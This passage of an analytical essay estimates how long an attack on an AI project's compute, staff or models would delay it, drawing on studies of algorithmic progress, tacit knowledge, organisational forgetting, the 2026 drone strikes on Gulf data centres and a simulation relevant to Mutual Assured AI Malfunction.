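The 52 and 37 days are how long the project needs to reach the capability it would have had before, but its rivals will have improved their models in the meantime. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 if compute stayed the same. If the project used the full 90 days for its second attempt, its model would be about 0.15 points better than the lost one, while the frontier would have advanced by about 0.28. That would leave the project 0.13 points behind, or nearly three months of progress at the frontier. Because the contribution of methods is uncertain, the gap could be anything from two weeks to five months. This assumes that the rivals add chips and the project doesn't.

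Some gains also appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, well below that of the largest runs, gives a factor of about 350, but this extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the exact factor is unreliable. In their reconstruction, the switch to the transformer and the corrected balance between data and network size account for 88% of all efficiency gains since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for such scale-dependent effects and judged them negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers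 them well established and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough compute to use it.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a project that keeps its whole cluster also keeps the benefit of these methods, but one that loses most of its chips loses some algorithmic efficiency too. Their argument is also a reason to doubt annual rates for a repeated run, because part of the measured improvement may come from applying the same design at ever larger scale. Their example is a modern transformer with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. As developers train it with more and more compute, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A project that repeats a modern recipe on a cluster of the same size gets none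 of that 63% growth. For such a project, 3 times a year may already be optimistic.

The example also assumes that new ideas keep arriving, but finding them takes compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that improvements that matter at large scale can look modest in small tests, so a project without enough chips may fail to notice them. If an attack halved the project's pace of progress for six months, the repeat would take 68 days instead of 52 if the normal pace was 3 times a year, and 58 days instead of 37 if it was 6 times. If the attack stopped experiments completely and nothing useful arrived from outside, the repeat would take the full 90 days, though this is unlikely because other developers publish their work. A project would also slow its own progress if it moved its remaining chips from experiments to the repeated run.

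### Data and earlier models as tools

A project can replace some of its data even if every copy is gone. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A project that lost such a selection could download the archive and filter it again, which takes work but needs no new discovery. Material commissioned from experts and private training environments would be harder to replace.

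Earlier models can produce training data for new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which can save a great deal of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute. He adds that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, but does not by itself take a developer beyond that level. If a project loses what would have been its best model, it can use its older models to bring a new one up to their level, but has to train in the ordinary way to go further.

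A project that had lost all its weights could try to train new models on exchanges with a rival's public model, if the rival failed to stop it. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic said MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train its own.

Models also write code and help to run experiments, though how much they help is uncertain. In a survey by METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR has reasons to think these estimates are too high. Its own staff, who know of past research in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary on Globaia's website, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving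 its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase, mostly by assisting researchers. If so, a company in Anthropic's position that lost the use of its models would fall back to about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

OpenAI's researchers are also coming to depend on this help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A project that still had its saved weights would need chips to run these assistants. After an attack on its hardware, it would have to divide its remaining chips among running its existing models as assistants, testing new ideas and repeating the lost run.

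## How far researchers and their know-how survive an attack

A training recipe saves time only if someone can follow it. The estimates for repeating a lost run assume that the people who designed it are still at work. Those who expect a quick recovery usually go further and argue that people matter more than equipment because they are harder to replace. A company can buy new chips, but an experienced researcher takes years to train.

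### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

This claim is hard to test because good scientists and good equipment tend to end up in the same places, so comparing strong and weak departments can't show which of the two made the difference. The economist Fabian Waldinger instead studied two events that each removed one and largely spared the other. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs wrecked university buildings. Some departments lost many people or much of their space while others lost nothing, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research. Waldinger compared how the output of German and Austrian physics, chemistry and mathematics departments changed from then until 1980.

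Waldinger (2016) found in *Bombs, brains, and science* that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not persist. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move an average department from the middle of the ranking to below about 58% of the others, and the loss of facilities would move it to below about 52%. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists.

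The finding about buildings is more relevant to an attack on a data centre, and it suggests that a project could recover, since departments that kept their people recovered from the physical damage. But the fourfold difference is between losing equal percentages of scientists and facilities, and an attacker may be able to destroy a far larger share of a project's equipment than of its staff. If the effects grew in proportion, losing 40% of the facilities would hurt as much in the short run as losing 10% of the scientists.

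AI research also depends more heavily on equipment. A mathematician in 1935 could work with a library and a blackboard, and a chemist whose laboratory had burned down could perhaps borrow a bench. AI researchers need large amounts of compute to test their ideas. Losing a tenth of its chips would therefore probably set an AI company back more than losing a tenth of its buildings set back a chemistry department. Nobody knows how much more, because no comparable study of AI companies exists.

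A loss that has disappeared by the end of a study spanning decades may still have lasted for years, and a contest between AI projects could end before such a recovery. The lasting harm from dismissals may also be a poor guide to what an AI project would suffer. German universities had to fill their posts after driving many of the best candidates out of the country, whereas an AI company that loses researchers can recruit from its competitors at once if it has the money.

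### Know-how that documents do not hold

Waldinger measured how much people matter but did not show what they know beyond what is in their papers. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took up that question in a study of nuclear weapons design. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Their example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could teach a child through written instructions.

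In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design work stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". The physics would still be in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

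Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. When the American laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943, the physicists already had the basic idea, and some thought the rest would be easy. The first plan, drawn up the previous autumn, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the study. Most of the growth came from practical problems that had looked simple in advance.

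The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Some of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of missing know-how. Britain is a more telling example because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The British copy also took longer than the original and had a significantly different design. The few scientists who returned probably knew only parts of what the whole team had known.

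An AI project that loses its computers but keeps its staff is in a much better position than either country. It would be most like Los Alamos after a fire. The history is a warning mainly for a project that loses its people and hopes to recover from its files, and for a rival that steals the files and expects to catch up at once.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired or left. If frontier AI is similar, a staff of several thousand could include a much smaller group whose loss would matter most. Nobody outside the companies knows how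 large that group is.

MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and all three apply at least as well to AI. Later programmes learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, people can bring relevant skills from neighbouring fields, and there may be a simpler route to a cruder result. The people rebuilding an AI model know that the task is possible, can hire engineers who have trained other models, and may accept a less polished version if time is short.

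### How quickly a team forgets

People keep tacit knowledge alive by using it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suppose that weapons know-how might vanish only after a break of about two generations. Supporters of nuclear testing, citing the American moratorium of 1958–1961, argued that scientists' judgement could fade in three to five years without tests, though they had an interest in a low figure because they wanted testing to continue. When American testing ended in the 1990s, the laboratories turned to simulations and tried to train newcomers to look after weapons they could not test. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons scientists, describes how even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team.

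AI researchers who have lost their cluster are in a similar position to weapons designers who can't run tests. The researchers can read, write code and try things on small models, but they can't practice dealing with the faults that appear only in the largest runs.

In a 2000 study of the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner, the economist C. Lanier Benkard examined how quickly such knowledge fades. The hours per aircraft fell as Lockheed built more of them, but rose again after production slowed. Benkard attributed the rise to organisational forgetting, in which a company loses experience because workers leave, change jobs or get out of practice. He estimated that Lockheed lost roughly 40% of its accumulated experience each year unless new production replaced it.

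If E is a team's stock of experience and it keeps 61% of that stock each year, then after t years without practice it has:

E × 0.61^t

The effect on the work is smaller than the loss of experience, because the first units of experience teach the most. Suppose, as an illustration, that each doubling of experience cuts the labour for a task by 20%. The labour then varies with E^(−0.32), and interruptions of different lengths have these effects:

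| Time without practice | Experience lost | Extra labour for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2% | 1% |
| 3 months | 12% | 4% |
| 6 months | 22% | 8% |
| 1 year | 39% | 17% |
| 2 years | 63% | 37% |

By these figures, researchers would lose almost no skill during a pause as short as OpenAI's in August 2026. They would lose a noticeable amount over a year or two, but would still be far from starting over.

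Aircraft workers may not forget even that fast. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes economists' research on costs before and after strikes at two manufacturers, including Lockheed, which was building the same L-1011. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line during the strikes, so the company stayed in practice even though the striking workers did not. The two findings can both be true, since most workers return after a short strike, while a long slump in orders leads to layoffs and transfers. For an AI project, this suggests keeping a core of experienced people at work on whatever hardware is left.

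AI methods also change faster than airliners, so some of what a team forgets in a year would have been out of date anyway. The team may be held back more by what it didn't learn while its rivals were running large experiments.

### Losing staff without violence

Government orders removed the scientists in Waldinger's study from their posts. A modern project can also lose researchers without an attack, most simply when a rival hires them. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta did recruit several OpenAI researchers that summer, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who became chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. Smaller companies are more exposed. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI executive, lost its chief technology officer and another co-founder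 to OpenAI in January 2026.

OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two months after Altman's remark. This is weak evidence that the company could absorb the departures, because most of the work on GPT-5 must have been finished by then. Any harm would be more likely to appear in later models, where outsiders cannot separate it from other influences.

Unlike destruction, recruitment also gives a rival the working time that the first company loses, along with whatever knowledge the recruit may lawfully use. An engineer who changes employers can teach her new colleagues directly, whereas Soviet engineers could not learn the skills they lacked from the documents that Fuchs passed on. Departures can even create a rival, as when a group of senior staff left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021.

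A project is less likely to lose a skill when more people share it. Suppose each team member has a 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others. The chance of losing a skill is then 10% if only one person has it, 1% if two do, and 0.1% if three do. A hypothetical project with 200 essential skills would lose an average of 20 if each belonged to one person, but only two if each belonged to a pair. Real departures are less independent, since friends follow one another and a rival may recruit a whole team, so a skill shared only within one team is more likely to be lost than these figures suggest.

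Security rules can slow work and reduce how much know-how researchers share. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its protection against espionage, partly by limiting who could know about sensitive projects. During the development of one model, staff had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Such rules make theft harder, but they also leave each piece of know-how with fewer people and make researchers less likely to hear how another team solved the same problem. A project that responds to an attack by dividing its staff into isolated groups may therefore lose more know-how the next time someone leaves.

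Suspicion within a team can do similar damage. After the ByteDance intern's interference, any researcher there who got a strange result had reason to suspect a colleague as well as a bug. A manager who suspects an insider may withdraw access from many innocent people, who then can't do their jobs until an investigation clears them. No AI company has published an estimate of how much work is lost this way.

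Trust broke down at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The board reinstated Altman within days and the staff stayed, so OpenAI lost little research time. The crisis showed that almost an entire workforce could threaten to leave within a week, even with every computer intact. But they could have kept working together at Microsoft, and their shared know-how would have survived even if OpenAI had collapsed.

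### When models do part of the research

An attack on a data centre leaves human researchers unharmed, but AI systems are doing a growing part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) presents public benchmarks and internal evidence on how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. In one benchmark, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the work and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Repeating a lost training run requires a similar ability, although a frontier run is far larger than the computation behind a typical paper, and the model can do the task only if the code and data have survived.

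Inside the company, Claude now writes most of the code. Press accounts of the essay disagree about the exact share in their very titles, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Either figure would overstate how much of the research has passed to models, because writing code is only one part of it. The Next Web reports that people reviewing the code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company cites Amdahl's law as the explanation. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then:

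overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code once took 60% of a team's time and models now do it ten times faster. The team becomes about 2.2 times faster overall, and even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. If the team then lost all its models, its work would take 2.2 times as long as just before the attack. Losing a few models might make no difference for a while, because reviewers would still have a backlog to read.

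Other measures assess research more directly. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, raised their output about fourfold, according to the news site gentic.news. When the company compared models with people at choosing the next step in research sessions, its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On the hardest open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points. gentic.news adds that people still have better research taste, meaning the judgement of which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

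These are a company's measurements of its own product, and the fourfold figure is a matter of opinion. In the same month, METR's respondents gave a multiplier of 2 for the value of their work, and METR thought even that was too high. Individual output also differs from a company's overall progress. If everyone produces four times as many experiments but the cluster can run only twice as many, half of them wait. For OpenAI, the available measure is how much its researchers use coding agents, which Epoch AI found was doubling about every month. This measures input, so running ten agents on a bad idea raises it as much as running them on a good one.

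If Anthropic's researchers are right about their fourfold gain, losing their models would cut their individual output by 75%. METR guesses that the company's overall pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the earlier rate, a loss of 40%. METR had access to the company and measured something closer to progress, so its figure is probably the better guide to how much an attack would slow the project.

A trained model's weights hold skills that nobody has written down as instructions, yet anyone with access can copy them exactly. MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction doesn't cover this combination. Unlike a researcher, a stored model doesn't retire, join a competitor or get out of practice. After a two-year interruption it would work as well as when it was saved, though its knowledge would be two years old. The project has to save notes and results from the model's past sessions separately.

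An automated researcher can't work without chips to run on, even if a stored copy of the model survives the attack. Human researchers whose cluster has burned down can still plan, write and talk to colleagues. Because the same chips run both the automated researchers and the experiments, losing them reduces both the research labour and the capacity to test ideas.

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let the pace of research be:

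pace = √(L × X)

Here L is research labour and X is the compute for experiments, each as a share of its level before the attack. The attack doesn't affect human labour, but the labour of models falls in proportion to the chips lost. The equal weight on labour and experiments and the shares of work in the table are invented assumptions.

| Who does the research | Pace after losing half the chips | Pace after losing nine tenths |
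|---|---|---|
| People only | 71% | 32% |
| People a quarter, models three quarters | 56% | 18% |
| Models only | 50% | 10% |

The bottom row corresponds to the last of three futures that Anthropic describes, in which AI systems build their own successors and, according to gentic.news, compute determines the speed of progress. The survival of the human staff would then barely speed up recovery. According to The Decoder, Anthropic places itself in another of the three, in which efficiency keeps rising but people still choose the direction. In the remaining future, the trend stalls, so people would continue to do much of the work and a project would keep more of its pace after an attack.

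A project could do better than the table suggests. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the chips don't all have to be in one place, so a company could keep its agents running on rented machines or on those that normally serve customers. Renting would mean putting its most valuable weights on someone else's computers just after an attack, which a cautious company might refuse to do. The company could also give the agents priority on the surviving chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

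People who have models do most of their coding may also find it harder to code by hand again. If Benkard's rate applied to them, a programmer who had not written code by hand for a year would have lost about 40% of her experience, although reviewing the models' code probably preserves some of it. Once replacement chips arrive, a project can start thousands of copies of a model at full skill on the same day, while a newly hired researcher may need months to become useful. As a project automates more of its research, its recovery therefore depends more on the supply of hardware.

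## How long it takes to replace destroyed computing capacity

A project can copy its weights to another site, but the only backup for a chip is another chip, which costs as much as the first. A company short of compute will use a spare chip immediately rather than store it. Developers also concentrate their hardware. Help Net Security describes frontier data centres that hold tens of thousands of graphics processors, with their power and cooling equipment, in a single building. If an attack destroys the building, the owner has to buy all of that equipment again.

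Replacement time depends on what the attack destroyed besides the chips. If the building and its power supply survive, the owner needs only new chips; otherwise, the owner has to rebuild before new chips are of any use. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large data centre typically takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (before any delays from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, so a well-funded project in a favourable place can go much faster.

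These estimates exclude the planning and land permits that come before construction. A company rebuilding on its own land could skip much of that work. It might also keep its grid connection, which new projects in some countries wait years to get. During rebuilding, it probably couldn't move its replacement chips into an older data centre. The densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, and buildings designed for less demanding equipment can't run them without reconstruction, according to Help Net Security.

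### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The best evidence on repair times comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, this was the first time a military attack had physically disrupted a large commercial cloud. The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

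AWS warned from the start that recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March. By 30 April, 37 of its services in the UAE were still disrupted and it expected recovery there to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS's Bahrain region went completely offline in April when a second of its availability zones (clusters of one or more data centres) failed.

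In September AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to the Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing the damaged infrastructure. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE had still not returned, almost eight months after the first strikes. AWS plans its next announcement on Bahrain for early 2027. The case therefore gives only a minimum recovery time. If AWS has to build from scratch in the UAE and takes the usual 22 months, counted from the attack, it would finish in January 2028.

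Customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent, and that those with backups could restore them elsewhere. They could do this because AWS had machines available in other countries. An AI developer that had lost its largest cluster would need far more chips than a ride-hailing company, and it would probably have to take them from other users.

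AWS designed its regions so that the remaining zones could take over if one failed, but the strikes damaged several zones at once. Further attacks interrupted the repairs. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. An AI project attacked in peacetime might avoid the shipping problem but could still face repeated strikes and a shortage of equipment.

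Amazon could serve many of its customers from elsewhere, so it had less reason to pay for fast replacement than a government that believed it was in a race. The damaged sites also ran general cloud services, while clusters for training frontier models use denser equipment that may be harder to replace. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

### How a growing stock of chips recovers

A country can regain its former total of compute long before anyone rebuilds the sites it lost, because companies are always building other data centres. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock doubles every year. Companies add 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, at an even pace within each year. An attack destroys half of the existing stock but doesn't disrupt construction or chip deliveries.

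| Time after the attack | Stock without the attack | Stock with the attack | How far behind the original path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 50 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 150 | 100 | 6 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 150 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 350 | 3 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 750 | 6 weeks |

After six months the country is back at 100 units, though it would otherwise have had 150. The shortfall stays at 50 units until the destroyed chips would have gone out of use anyway, but it matters less as the total grows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that companies replace their chips and servers every three to six years.

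The country never recovers the computing that the missing chips would have done. Without the attack, it would have had an average of 150 units running during the first year. It averages 100 instead, so it loses a third of that year's computing, even though its stock returns to its pre-attack level after six months.

If an attack destroys a fraction d of the stock, and companies add a fraction a of the original stock each year, the time needed to return to the old level is:

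recovery time = d / a years

If a country's computing stock is doubling every year, the country adds as much capacity in the first year as it started with, so it can replace even a 90% loss in just under 11 months. If it added only a quarter of its original stock each year, it would need two years to replace a loss of half. Compute is easy to replace now largely because companies are buying so much of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion.

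*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a similar effect when a developer slows down by choice. In its model of AI restraint, installed compute keeps growing whatever the developer does, so a developer that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. The same could be true of an attacked project that stopped work for long enough. In the illustration, a project whose compute followed the national total and that did nothing for a year would resume with 150 units, 50% more than it had on the day of the attack.

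### When new chips stop arriving

All of this assumes that chip production continues. Suppose instead that an attack leaves the 100 existing units intact but stops deliveries for two years. For the first six months, the country has more compute than it would have had if it had lost half its chips but kept its supply. After that it has less, and at the end of the two years it still has 100 units instead of 350.

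A developer that expects to reach its goal in three months would be hurt more by losing the chips it already has than by losing next year's supply. If the goal is several years away, losing future supply would be worse, because the developer will do most of its computing on chips that haven't been made yet.

Chip production is also harder to replace than a data centre. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with very short-wavelength light, and only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build the machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or become independent only in the late 2030s if the United States tightens and enforces its export restrictions.

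Those dates measure how long it takes to learn an industry that others have already mastered. A manufacturer rebuilding a plant it had run before would have experienced staff and established suppliers, so it should need less time. A country that imports its chips can also lose its supply without a physical attack if a foreign government cuts it off.

### Simulating the destruction of compute

A published simulation of physical attacks on American and Chinese compute combines this kind of arithmetic with a forecast of software progress. It estimates how long a country could prevent a rival from training a model above a given level of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It uses the levels that a published forecast associates with an AI system better than any human at AI research, and with superintelligence.

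The simulation starts from a forecast of the world's compute and divides it between countries using data from Epoch AI. China begins with about 14% of the total. The author reduces this to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States will by then have partly cut off China's legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips. A separate model estimates algorithmic progress from compute, since experiments and AI research assistants both need chips. The author removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches the chosen level.

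The scenarios differ in what the attack removes and whether the attacker keeps going:

| What the attack removes | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Most of the future supply of chips | A peak delay nearly ten times larger, which shrinks if the attack comes late |
| Existing compute and future supply together | A similar peak, but later attacks keep more of their effect |
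| Both, followed by the destruction of 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

A single attack on existing chips has a small effect because the stock keeps growing. Each year's additions exceed the previous year's, so even a country that has lost 90% of its compute soon has far more new chips than it lost. Repeated destruction does more because it also removes the replacements. Since extra compute brings diminishing returns in research, losing the same number of chips also harms a project much more when it has almost none left than when it is well equipped.

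The author suggests treating physical destruction as a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, so the longer delays must come from earlier attacks. By the last year, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs, and an attack on hardware can't undo its algorithmic progress. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because states would have the strongest evidence of a dangerous project near the end, when destroying its compute would achieve less.

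*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes, by argument rather than simulation, that sabotage would slow AI progress without permanently halting it. Some advances do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so destroying every such cluster might delay the most advanced systems but leave other research untouched. The simulation can't confirm this argument, because its author assumed that algorithms would keep improving on whatever compute remained.

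### Pooling what survives

A government can partly offset an attack by giving the surviving chips to its leading project. In the simulation, the government gives the project 90% of the country's remaining compute and 90% of the compute that companies build afterwards. The project stops serving customers, which had used 37% of its compute, and uses all its compute for research and development.

Suppose the leading project has 25 of a country's 100 units of compute, and about 16 of them are left for research after it serves its customers. If an attack destroys half of all the compute in the country, the project would have about 8 units left for research. But if the government gives it 90% of the surviving 50 units, it has 45, almost three times as many as it had for research before the attack. With these numbers, pooling compute this way would restore the project's research to its old level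 unless the attack destroyed more than about 82% of the country's compute.

In the simulation, pooling compute almost cancels the delay from an attack on both existing compute and future chip supply. When the attack reduces only chip supply, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. An attacker could therefore speed up its rival if the attack frightens the rival's government into pooling compute.

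Pooling compute can offset the losses from an attack only if the country has not already pooled it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will concentrate its compute in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to the leading American ones. If China does this before an attack, it will have much less to gain from pooling afterwards. The United States divides its compute among several competing companies, so it probably has more to gain.

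Pooling also has drawbacks that the illustration leaves out. Scattered chips of different kinds are less useful for one large training run than a single cluster, though they can still run experiments. The other developers would have little compute left to test their own ideas. Customers whose service stopped would stop paying, so the government would have to find another source of money for the next round of data centres.

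### What would lengthen or shorten the delay

The simulation assumes that the country keeps building as fast as before, whatever the cost. Its author accepts that investors and insurers would probably hesitate to pay for data centres that an enemy might destroy, and presents the results as what would happen if a government paid instead. If nobody did, the delay would be longer. If the attack in the earlier illustration also halves all future additions, the country needs a year to return to 100 units instead of six months. After two years it has 200 units, compared with 400 if there had been no attack, and it stays a year behind for as long as the slower building continues.

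There is some evidence from the Gulf on how investors react. EnterpriseAM cites analysts who say that work on more than $100 billion of AI construction in the region has generally continued. A senior Oracle executive told The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company had added a couple of data centres in those two countries over six months and would open more. He was selling those services, though, and he also said that customers were putting off routine purchases. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned share of a five-gigawatt complex in the UAE. The UAE is considering underground and more widely dispersed sites, which would cost more.

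Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5% of the insured value. Their harshest scenario assumes a year's delay, a 20% rise in building costs and an annual war-insurance premium of 1% of capital costs. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE is worth about 8% less than one in the United States, which many investors could accept. But the scenario assumes a premium well below the 5% estimate and does not include the destruction of the data centre. So far, the war has made building in the Gulf slower and more expensive without stopping it. The attacks there destroyed only a small part of the world's compute, and investors might react very differently if a country had just lost half of its own.

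The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a country has only a share s of the compute it would otherwise have had, and its effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. It is then behind by:

lag = ln(1/s) / ln(G) years

If physical compute doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and a country stuck at half its planned compute is about five months behind. The lag is three months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and seven months if it improves 1.6-fold, the rate Gundlach measured in small models.

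Faster software progress therefore shortens the delay, provided it continues at the same speed after the attack. It may not, because losing chips also slows research. The simulation includes this effect, but the size of the effect depends on one model of how research works. The true delay is longer than simulated if progress depends on compute more than that model assumes, and shorter if progress depends more on ideas that researchers can test with little compute.

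The author also assumes that algorithmic improvements work equally well at every scale. If some help far more in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the simulation understates the delay.

The attacks in the simulation destroy only hardware and its supply. The country keeps its researchers, data and trained models. An attack that killed experienced staff or destroyed the only copies of important weights would cause a longer delay, as would a wider war that damaged the electricity supply or called engineers into the army. The range of one to five years is best read as the delay from destroying compute in a country that is otherwise unharmed and determined to continue.

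### Why the results do not carry over to cyberattacks

A cyberattack usually leaves the chips intact, so the compute returns once engineers have fixed the fault, whereas a destroyed chip's compute is lost until a replacement arrives. If a cyberattack takes half of a country's 100 units offline for two weeks, the country loses two weeks of work from 50 units. If the attack had destroyed those units and none were replaced within a year, the loss over that year would be 26 times as large. Entering "half the compute" into the simulation for both events would treat a short interruption as permanent destruction.

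The simulation can also understate the damage. It would record none from a cyberattack that corrupted a model or its training data but left every chip online. Some cyberattacks break equipment, as Stuxnet did, and the owner then has to replace it as they would after an explosion. Repeated attacks could also keep chips out of use for months if they caused faults faster than engineers could repair them.

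An attacker may find a cyber campaign hard to sustain. The simulation's author expects many cyberattacks to work only once, because each reveals a weakness that the defender can fix. *Against racing to AGI* adds that security at the most important projects will probably tighten as the stakes rise, and that better monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. To estimate the delay from a cyber campaign, a forecaster would need to know how often attacks succeed, how long each one keeps the chips from useful work, and how much of the work done in the meantime is corrupted.

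## When a delay becomes a lasting loss

Many critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) accept that an attack could slow a rival's AI project but doubt that it could do more. Wildeford and Delaney make this case, as does David Abecassis in *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay that MIRI published as his own view rather than the institute's. The argument has four premises: the knowledge needed to rebuild survives the attack, the target can replace everything else, the target chooses to continue, and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. If all four are true, the project finishes late and the attacker has gained only time.

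There is fairly good evidence that knowledge survives and that a project can replace its equipment. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could put its data centres in hardened sites underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would be slow and expensive. The largest data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But such a blockade would still be a delay, and the simulation of strikes on compute also produced delays of a few years at most.

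The argument is weaker on what the target decides to do and what its rivals do while it rebuilds.

### Whether the target carries on

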